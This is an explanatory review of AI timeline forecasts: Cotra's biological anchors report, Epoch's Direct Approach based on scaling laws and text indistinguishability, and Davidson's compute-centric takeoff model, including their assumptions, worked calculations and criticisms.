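# Successors to the biological anchors forecast: Epoch's Direct Approach and Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model

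## Cotra's 2020 forecast and Anson Ho's 2022 explanation of it

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report of more than 200 pages that estimates when TAI might arrive. Her method compares the amount of computation it might take to train a transformative system with the amount a developer could afford in a given year. She estimated the first amount by analogy with the human brain, the genome and evolution.

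Three later works build on Cotra's forecast. In 2022 Anson Ho explained her framework with diagrams and plain words in *Grokking bioanchors*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's Direct Approach replaced the biological analogies with measured patterns in how language models improve as they grow. Also in 2023, Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on its own development.

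### Terms

Researchers measure the computation ("compute") used to train an AI in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. Because the numbers are so large, they are usually written in the form 1e23, which means a 1 followed by 23 zeros. The largest published training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used roughly 1e23 FLOP. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 1e27 FLOP is about 4 OOMs more than AlphaStar used.

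Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute is physical FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If algorithms become four times as efficient as they were in 2020, a training run of 1e26 physical FLOP amounts to 4e26 effective FLOP on a 2020 base.

TAI is defined by its effect on the world, unlike artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that practised forecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, but the chance of TAI by then at only 3.75%. The tournament defined TAI as a year of more than 15% world economic growth, and AGI as roughly cheap AI that can fully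 substitute for human labour. Cotra's target is a "transformative model", a single trained model whose many running copies would together have an impact on the scale of TAI.

### How much compute training might take

Cotra first held algorithms fixed at their 2020 level and asked how much compute a transformative model would require. Her answer is a probability distribution, formed as a weighted mixture of six hypotheses called "anchors". Three anchors, which together have 65% of the weight, start from the size of the brain.

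By her central estimate a human brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 1e16, and that a neural network of that size would have about 3e14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training compute is then a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs, and Cotra estimated α at about 0.8 from earlier training runs. H is the effective horizon length. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, notes that Cotra's distributions centre on about 1e30 FLOP times H, so nearly everything still open at this point depends on H.

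Horizon length (H) is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. A model predicting the next word of a text gets feedback after one word, so H is a second or less. Cotra assumed an hour for learning an unfamiliar video game. She estimated that training a fairly small model to master new games as fast as a person would take 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. With a horizon of one second, the same model would have cost about $56,000.

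Cotra's case for a long horizon H was that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training procedures were nowhere near that efficient. The language model GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of human reading and was still less useful than a person in virtually every language-based job. Developers would therefore probably have to train models in the skill of learning itself. Humans got that skill from natural selection, where feedback arrives about once a generation. By analogy, H could be months or years.

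But human judges can reward steps that usually lead to success later, so that training need not wait for the final outcome, and long chains of reasoning may break down into short ones. OpenAI's Dota bot beat people in matches of about 20 minutes, although its training horizon was only about two minutes, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra also tried a toy calculation in which a fraction q of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The overall horizon is 4.4 subjective years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8.

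Cotra treated everything from one subjective second to about 32 subjective years as possible, and divided the range into three bands of three orders of magnitude each. These are the short, medium and long neural network anchors.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
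| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H up to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
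| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

Cotra's low extreme is based on a human lifetime. A brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 1e24 FLOP, only ten times AlphaStar's training run. She raised this by about three orders of magnitude, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. She then discounted the low end of the range because, if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. For the high extreme, evolution, she assumed 1e21 animals alive at any moment over 1e16 seconds, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm (1e4 FLOP per second). She presents the weights she gives the anchors as her own judgment.

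### From a requirement to a date

The other half of the calculation is three forecasts, which Cotra made far more quickly than the first half. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about 6 OOMs. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a total reduction of 1 to 5 OOMs depending on the anchor. For this last rate, Cotra took one measured on image classifiers and slowed it down, and the result proved much too slow.

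The price of compute and the level of spending determine how much compute a developer could buy each year. Algorithmic progress shifts the distribution of compute requirements downwards. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of that distribution that lies below the affordable amount, or equivalently the chance that affordable effective compute has passed the requirement. Cotra's inputs give about 8% by 2030, 46 or 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

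Strictly speaking, this is the date when someone could afford the compute for TAI. TAI itself could come later, if regulation or a shortage of data delayed it, or earlier, if there were a cheaper way to build it. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancel out and rounded her median to 2050. She considered 2040 the most aggressive plausible median and 2080 the most conservative. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

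The forecast date depends on the compute gap and the growth rate of effective compute. For example, suppose that training TAI with the algorithms of December 2026 would take 1e34 FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, so the gap is a factor of 20 million, or 7.3 OOMs. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait for TAI in years is 7.3 divided by the base-10 logarithm of g.

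| Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 13.1 years | early 2040 |
| 5-fold | 10.4 years | mid-2037 |
| 10.7-fold | 7.1 years | start of 2034 |

The middle row uses only the growth in physical compute, which Epoch AI (2026) puts at fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. The other two rows use figures from a comparison by John Crox, which Scott Alexander discusses in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. The 3.6 figure is the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected, and 10.7 is the growth that Epoch AI's later data imply.

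The base year also matters. If the 1e34 FLOP had referred to 2020 algorithms, as Cotra's figures do, a run in 2026 would benefit from six years of algorithmic progress. At a threefold gain per year, the algorithmic part of Crox's higher figure, that progress would multiply the run's effective compute by about 730. The gap would shrink to 4.4 orders of magnitude, and closing it at 10.7-fold growth per year would take a little over four years.

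An error of one order of magnitude in the compute requirement moves the date by only 1.8 years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster. The growth inputs affect the date more. When Hadshar put the tournament forecasters' figures into Cotra's model, with compute prices halving every 4.1 years and spending doubling only every 8.4, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090 without any change to the anchors.

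### Ho's explanation

Ho suspected that most people who had heard of the report's conclusions had not read it, and he wrote for them. He reports Cotra's probabilities and makes no forecast of his own. He explains how the probabilities depend on one another and where he thinks the weak points are.

Ho splits the question "when will TAI be developed?" into how much compute training would take with 2020 algorithms and how likely it is that someone can afford that much in a given year. He considers the second question relatively straightforward, since there are trends to extrapolate. The first, he writes, "opens a big can of worms", because it needs a reference class and none is obvious. However, the forecast went most wrong in its estimate of algorithmic progress, which is part of the second question.

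The rest of the forecast depends on the assumption that compute is the main bottleneck. Ho gives several reasons to believe it. Many deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more compute. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, show that performance improves regularly as runs get larger. By his figures, compute had also grown 10 billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved only 44-fold since 2012. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 44-fold figure comes from a single image-recognition task.

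Cotra treats the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. Ho points out that this settles little until one decides what counts as "training" a brain. Thirty-two years of one person's life and the whole history of animals with neurons are both defensible readings, and they differ by well over ten orders of magnitude. Ho also suspects that the anchors shape the forecast more than the definition of transformative AI does, because Cotra would probably have used the same anchors for a somewhat different target. If he is right, the forecast is less specific to economic transformation than its title suggests.

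A narrower assumption is that TAI arrives as one very large trained model. Ho defends it as a kind of soft upper bound, because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach and anything cleverer should come sooner. That holds only if the brute-force approach works at all. He follows Cotra in naming horizon length as the largest single uncertainty. (He also gives the short-horizon anchor 15% and the long-horizon one 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights.)

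Near the end, Ho briefly lists three objections and leaves them mostly open. The first is that compute may not still be the main bottleneck in a decade, and he answers it only with the reasons he has already given. The second is that biological anchors may not be a valid way to estimate training requirements. Here he refers to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who rejected the whole method, and to a response by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful, a more modest defence than the forecast's median of 2052 might suggest. The third objection is that the model may not account for new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, or outside events that delay development. Ho cites Cotra's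 own view that the model overstates the chances of transformative AI in the near future, when unforeseen obstacles matter most, and understates them in the far future, when researchers will have had time to find other paths.

### The requirement distribution and the fixed trends

Barnett had criticised Cotra's report before he co-wrote the Direct Approach. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, he observed that her compute requirements span more than 20 orders of magnitude, with non-negligible probability from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP, and doubted that such a wide distribution should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. The distribution is also hard to test, because a training run that fails to produce TAI is evidence only against the anchors at or below its size. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is below the short-horizon median even after the 730-fold adjustment for better algorithms,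 so only the lifetime anchor has been even roughly tested. Barnett and Besiroglu responded by dropping the anchors and estimating the requirement from the measured performance of language models.

Barnett mainly criticized the other half of the model, which uses single guesses for the price, spending and algorithm forecasts and leaves their uncertainty out of the final distribution. Cotra's three curves also depend only on the date, so compute gets cheaper at the same pace whether or not AI systems are helping to design the chips. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky mentioned this as one reason Cotra's dates might be too late. AI that falls short of transformative could still earn a great deal of money and help researchers make compute cheaper and more efficient. That would pay for larger models, which would help more. Davidson built his model around this feedback loop.

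## The Direct Approach (2023): estimating training compute from scaling laws

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert could not tell from a human scientist's. They treat that amount as an upper bound on the compute needed for TAI. They start from the model's prediction error, which developers already track.

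### Prediction error as distance from human text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each token by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. Chinchilla, a model DeepMind trained in 2022, has a loss of about 1.94 nats by the formula below, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of roughly one in seven.

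Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how loss depends on size and data. They fitted this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The last two terms, which together are the reducible loss, shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so the loss approaches E. Hoffmann and colleagues describe E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face because most sentences could continue in several ways.

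Cross-entropy is the entropy of human text plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true ones. If E is the entropy of human text, then the reducible loss is this KL divergence.

### From divergence to a judge

An ideal judge would know exactly how likely each token is to come from a human writer and from the model. The judge starts at even odds and reads a text of unknown origin. Each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two probabilities, and the judge stops at 90% confidence either way. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test.

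Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.20 nats of evidence. The judge ends on the right side nine times in ten, so the average net evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. The KL divergence is the average evidence per token, so the ideal judge needs about 1.76 divided by the reducible loss. (Strictly, the loss gives the evidence per token of human text. For text from the model the divergence runs in the other direction and can have a different value.)

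People are worse at this. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge updates in the same direction as the ideal one but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor. A judge who notices only one fiftieth of the available evidence has a slowdown of 50. The k-performance of a model is then the average number of tokens a human judge must see to tell its output reliably from a human expert's:

k = slowdown × 1.76 / reducible loss

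The argument also assumes that indistinguishability implies competence. If a model's scientific papers had defects that a scientist's papers lacked, a good enough judge could use those defects to tell the two apart. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster can recognise as a program only after 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so the program must play at about grandmaster level. The reverse does not hold, because a program can play superb Go in a style no human would use. Imitating humans is therefore sufficient for competence but may take more compute than other routes, so the resulting estimate is an upper bound.

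### A worked example

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the scaling law, its reducible loss is 0.084 + 0.163, or about 0.25 nats per token. An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to identify its text, and a human judge would need about 380 if the slowdown is 53, Epoch's median guess.

If the target is an average scientific paper, which Epoch puts at 5,600 tokens, k must reach 5,600. At the same slowdown, this requires the reducible loss to fall to 53 × 1.76 / 5,600, or about 0.017. Reaching that loss with the least compute takes a model with 83 trillion parameters trained on 41 quadrillion tokens. Training compute is approximately 6ND, so this run would use about 2e31 FLOP, 35 million times as much as Chinchilla's.

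Compute has to grow this much because k rises only as the 0.15 power of compute. Making the text ten times as long, or the judge ten times as quick, raises the required compute by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

### The forecast

Epoch AI built an interactive forecast on this method. It polled its own staff for the two inputs that nobody had measured. They gave k an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, or nearly four papers. They gave the slowdown factor a median of 53.1, with 70% of the probability between 9.84 and 290. At both medians, the requirement is about 1e35 FLOP. If the two guesses are independent and the scaling law's constants are exact, the 80% range for the requirement is about 1e26 to 1e44 FLOP. That is about as wide as the distribution Barnett had criticised Cotra for.

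Epoch then makes two adjustments. The first accounts for TAI not having arrived by the time the largest training runs reached about 1e25 FLOP. Epoch treats the arrival of TAI as a random event that becomes more likely each year as training runs grow, and updates on the years that passed without it. It does this rather than just cutting off everything below 1e25 because a failure at 1e25 is also some evidence against 2e25. The second adjustment is needed because the method gives an upper bound. Epoch multiplies each requirement's distance from 1e25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so 2e31 becomes about 3e29. The 5/7 reflects a judgment that the bound is probably not more than a few orders of magnitude too high.

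The rest of the model extrapolates from the largest training run of 2023, which it assumes costs $61 million and buys about 2.4e25 FLOP, at 4e17 FLOP per dollar. Spending grows by 146% to 246% a year until it nears a ceiling somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output. Hardware improves in line with projections for leading graphics chips, plus a bonus for specialised designs. Algorithmic progress starts from the rate in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which Epoch adjusts by another polled factor and caps at a polled limit.

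The forecast's median date for TAI is 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Epoch warns that these figures are not its authors' all-things-considered views, and the authors have given later dates elsewhere. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Barnett's median date for economic growth above 5% a year at about 2035 to 2040. The description of another podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, gives Besiroglu's timeline as 2045 or later.

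The median has also changed with the inputs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, recorded a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050 under Epoch's 2023 defaults, which had spending growing by 34% to 91% a year. In October 2023 Epoch raised its growth rates for both spending and algorithms, basing the spending rate on the trend in all significant training runs instead of only the largest. In January 2024 it stopped rescaling the results as if TAI were certain to arrive this century, which by itself would have pushed the median later. The faster growth rates therefore probably explain most of the shift from 2036 to 2029. However, in May 2024 Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a guide to the method, gave the median as 2033, and no entry in Epoch's update log accounts for that figure.

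The technical appendix to the forecast still lists older inputs, including the 34% to 91% range for spending. Its formula multiplies spending by one plus the percentage, so growth of "146% to 246%" means that spending multiplies by 2.46 to 3.46 each year, not by 1.46 to 2.46.

### The corrected scaling law

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found errors in the scaling law itself in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the same formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed, and the original paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely. The rounding alone nearly doubles the compute requirement in the worked example. The new fit puts the optimal ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter,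 which is what DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the old fit implied about 70.

With the new constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.16 nats and the requirement for a paper-length text falls from 2e31 to 1.7e29 FLOP. When Convergence Analysis put these constants into the notebook that accompanies Barnett and Besiroglu's paper, the median requirement fell from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The notebook's settings differ from those of the interactive forecast, so this ten-year shift can't be applied directly to the interactive forecast's date of 2029.

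Epoch's forecast page still lists the old constants and miscopies one of them, giving A as 306 instead of Hoffmann and colleagues' 406.4. This may only be a misprint, since Convergence Analysis lists 406 among the notebook's original constants. If the forecast did use 306, the requirement in the worked example would be 9e30 instead of 2e31, which is a small error by the standards of this method.

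The correction exposes a more serious problem, the uncertainty in E. The two fits differ in E by 0.12 nats, about seven times the reducible loss allowed for a paper-length text. Even the standard error of the new E, 0.03 nats, is nearly twice that allowance. If the true entropy of text were 0.03 nats below the fitted value, a model that met the target would be 0.047 nats away from human text, and the judge would identify it after about 2,000 tokens instead of 5,600.

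The true entropy may be lower than E, because E is the limit that one family of models approaches on one dataset, and that limit may include patterns the models cannot learn. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language models to measure how predictable English becomes given more of the preceding text. In many cases the remaining uncertainty was still falling at 10,000 characters. A model that takes in less text than that would miss some of this structure, and the fitted law would treat the resulting loss as irreducible. Barnett conceded to a critic that real models might never reach the entropy of English, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. He defended E as an approximation that becomes correct if the family of models is broad enough.

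### Extrapolation and scientific skill

The largest models used to fit the law had a little over 16 billion parameters, and the largest datasets had 500 billion tokens. The worked example uses over eight orders of magnitude more compute than a run combining the two would. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best achievable loss did not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grew, so small and large models led to different projections. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on DeepMind's data by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. The formula described the full dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the balance of model size and data derived from the law is robust, but the Direct Approach needs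 the level of the loss itself, to within about a hundredth of a nat.

Even an accurate forecast of loss might be of little use for predicting how well a model can do science. The scaling law describes text from the internet, as Epoch acknowledges, and loss is an average over all tokens, so the few tokens on which a scientific argument depends may hardly affect it. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, compared two ways to forecast benchmark scores. Predicting the score directly from the training budget worked better than predicting loss first and then converting it into a score, which compounded the errors. The Direct Approach involves more steps, from compute to loss to a judge's verdict to economic change.

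Barnett accepted part of this criticism too. Readers pointed out that science requires observing the world as well as writing about it. He replied that the method aims to predict when models can reason reliably over long texts, and he called it "questionable" to assume that TAI would follow.

### The slowdown factor

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the approach elegant and recommended publication. He described its output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional mainly on the scaling law continuing to hold. He had doubts about the slowdown factor, since a judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it and update faster. He thought it more likely that people sometimes misread the evidence altogether. He also noted that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a glaring mistake, like the malformed hands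 in some AI images. Evidence would then arrive in jumps, whereas the calculation assumes that the judge stops very close to 90%.

The compute requirement is very sensitive to the slowdown factor, as the figures for a 5,600-token paper show:

| Slowdown factor | FLOP, original constants | FLOP, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 4e42 | 8e38 |
| 10 | 1e36 | 2e33 |
| 53 | 2e31 | 2e29 |
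| 290 | 3e26 | 1e25 |

Assuming a slower judge lowers the estimate of the training compute needed for TAI. This is a problem for the premise that indistinguishability implies competence, which is convincing only if the judge would notice any defect that matters. With an ideal judge, the premise is nearly a logical truth, but the original constants then give a compute requirement above the median of Cotra's evolution anchor. With a slowdown of 53, the requirement is 11 orders of magnitude lower because the judge overlooks most of the evidence, which could include signs of bad science. The slowdown also strongly affects the forecast dates. When Convergence Analysis assumed a slowdown of only 2 to 5, the interactive forecast's median moved from 2033 to 2076.

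Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the factor. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and for accurate confidence. The researchers would then compare the number of words the volunteers uncovered with the number an ideal judge would need. No one appears to have published a report of running the experiment.

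### How well people recognise model text

Later studies have measured a related quantity, the share of texts that people classify correctly. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants could not distinguish news written by language models from news written by people, even when the model had only 7 billion parameters. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones.

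Experience with language models makes people much better at recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, showed people 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by AI. Those who rarely used language models for writing did little better than chance. The majority vote of five people who used them often was wrong about only one article. Together, the five also caught 29 of 30 articles by o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers, although one of them missed most of these.

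None of these studies gives a slowdown factor, because none calculated how soon an ideal judge would have decided. But they suggest that one constant cannot describe both groups of readers. They also show how far a model's style can diverge from its ability. The experienced readers relied mostly on favourite words and formulaic structure, which are weak evidence of whether a model can do science.

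Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found the opposite combination. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then chose which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. Most judges made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. Some judges took a mistake as a sign of humanity, so a model can pass this kind of test by hiding what it knows.

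Current training methods weaken the link further. The scaling law describes a model trained only to predict text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that prove correct. This can make a model's writing less like a human's while improving its work. The law also leaves out the compute a model uses to reason at length when it answers. The premise may still be true, but a low k-performance no longer suggests that a model is far from TAI, and the upper bound could be much too high.

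### What remains of Cotra's framework

Like Cotra's model, the Direct Approach combines a compute threshold with extrapolated trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. Epoch gives those trends ranges instead of single guesses, but AI still has no influence on its own development. Barnett and Besiroglu reject biology as the basis for the threshold, and they drop horizon length along with it. Cotra's threshold depended on how she weighted her anchors, which no experiment could settle. The threshold in the Direct Approach depends about equally on the slowdown factor and the target length k. An experiment could at least narrow down the slowdown factor, but Barnett and Besiroglu call the choice of k "extremely speculative".

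## Davidson's takeoff model (2023): how partial automation speeds up AI progress

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) keeps Cotra's assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, but also models how AI could speed up its own development. He asks how many years takeoff would last, defining it as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

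"Readily" means that an organisation could profitably do the engineering and reorganise its work to use AI for the task, and could finish within a year if it made this a priority. Automating a task also requires enough computers to run AI in place of everyone who does it. Tasks are weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, so 20% of tasks is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson says the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few successes such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

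These milestones describe what AI could do, and actual use may lag well behind. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guesses that the share of tasks AI actually performs would take about ten years to rise from 20% to 95%, even if the share it could perform took only three.

Davidson calculates the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute the stronger AI needs, and the speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows.

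### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20%. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he considers anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. The compute requirement for AGI, for which his median is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, limits how wide the gap can be. He doubted that 1e27 effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest run at the time, would be enough for 20% of tasks, so the gap should be under 9 OOMs.

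Davidson used evidence from language models to estimate a gap of about 5 OOMs. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. The full version of his analysis, the *Takeoff speeds report*, also uses Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of GPT models' benchmark scores. Under these extrapolations, the hardest benchmarks take 4 to 5 OOMs more compute to master than the easiest. Davidson reduced this to 3 because newer scaling laws are more efficient, then added 2 because jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

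Brain size suggests a smaller gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, needs 100 times the compute, so the gap is 2 OOMs. This estimate extrapolates very far from small differences between people. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, although a pocket calculator is far better than people at some tasks and useless at others.

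Horizon length, the wait for useful feedback in Cotra's framework, could widen the gap. If the first 20% of tasks need a horizon of only ten seconds but the hardest need a month, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

Automating only part of a job is difficult in practice, which narrows the gap. A job's tasks depend on one another, and businesses often take decades to reorganise around a machine that does only some of them. With only a year to adapt, they may get little use from an AI until it can do nearly the whole job.

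A reviewer of the draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, objected that Davidson had averaged the brain-size and benchmark comparisons. The reviewer argued that each comparison gives only a minimum value for the gap, because the economy's tasks differ in more ways than IQ levels or benchmarks do, so the highest minimum should count most. This is a good objection, and it implies a gap wider than 4 OOMs and a slower takeoff. Even so, the reviewer saw a good chance of a much faster takeoff than Davidson expected, because a new technique like chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason in steps, might suddenly make AI far more capable.

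### The speed without help from AI

The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Davidson uses continuous rates, so 31% annual growth multiplies a quantity by e^0.31, or about 1.36, in a year.

Davidson used past data to estimate how much progress research spending produces. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If cumulative spending grows by 25% a year, efficiency grows by 31% and doubles every 2.2 years. Hardware research has much higher returns, about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending. However, cumulative hardware spending was growing by only about 5% a year. Even if annual budgets began growing by 17%, cumulative spending would take about eight years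 to start growing faster than 10% a year.

Investment speeds up at "wake-up", when companies and governments recognise AI's economic and strategic potential. Davidson assumes that this happens once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. World spending on AI compute then doubles about every three years. He based this guess on the growth of chip makers, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War. Developers also use a rapidly growing share of the world's chips for the largest training run, until that share reaches a cap of about 10%. (Davidson describes this growth both as threefold a year and as a rate of 72%, which is only about twofold.)

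Together these trends raise effective compute by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and by 0.4 once the share of chips stops growing. At an average of 0.5, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would take 8 years. At the growth rates in Cotra's forecast, it would take 11 to 15 years.

### One cycle of the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) replaces this simple calculation with a simulation, in which AI's own work changes the growth rates. Epoch AI programmed it and published an online version with adjustable inputs, which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces. At each time step, the simulation goes through the following cycle:

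1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts this into the share of tasks that AI can perform. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP and 100% at 1e36.
3. If there is enough compute to run the AI, it takes over those tasks, and the people who did them move at once to the remaining ones.
4. The combined work of people and AI produces more goods, better chips and better algorithms.
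5. Higher GDP pays for more compute, and better chips and algorithms make each dollar go further, so the next training run is larger.

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch's mathematical account, the core of the simulation is three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. A simplified version, with people and AI but no machinery, shows how automation raises output:

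Y = (sum of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output and y is the amount of work done on each task. The parameter ρ sets how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes neglected tasks a serious bottleneck.

If AI takes over half of all tasks, twice as many people are available for each remaining task. Total output doubles if AI matches their output per task. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x).

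If AI does an unlimited amount of work on its own tasks, they disappear from the sum, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. The remaining tasks make up a share 1−x of the total, and each has 1/(1−x) times as much labour as before. Output therefore rises by a factor of

[(1−x) × (1/(1−x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, this is 1/(1−x)^3. Depending on how much AI labour is available, automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64.

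The same formula applies to research, which Davidson expects to be automated somewhat earlier than the rest of the economy. In the companion post, he guesses that by the time AI can automate 20% of the economy's tasks, it will have sped up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

The full simulation adds tasks that only machinery can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs without additional machinery would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. A shortage of compute for experiments can similarly slow software research.

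### How long takeoff lasts

The 8 years from the simple calculation become about 12 when the FTM models human investment in more detail and includes additional bottlenecks. Adding automation by AI cuts this to about 5 years. These results all use Davidson's best guess for each input. Epoch also ran the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges Davidson considered plausible (a Monte Carlo simulation), and the median takeoff was about 3 years.

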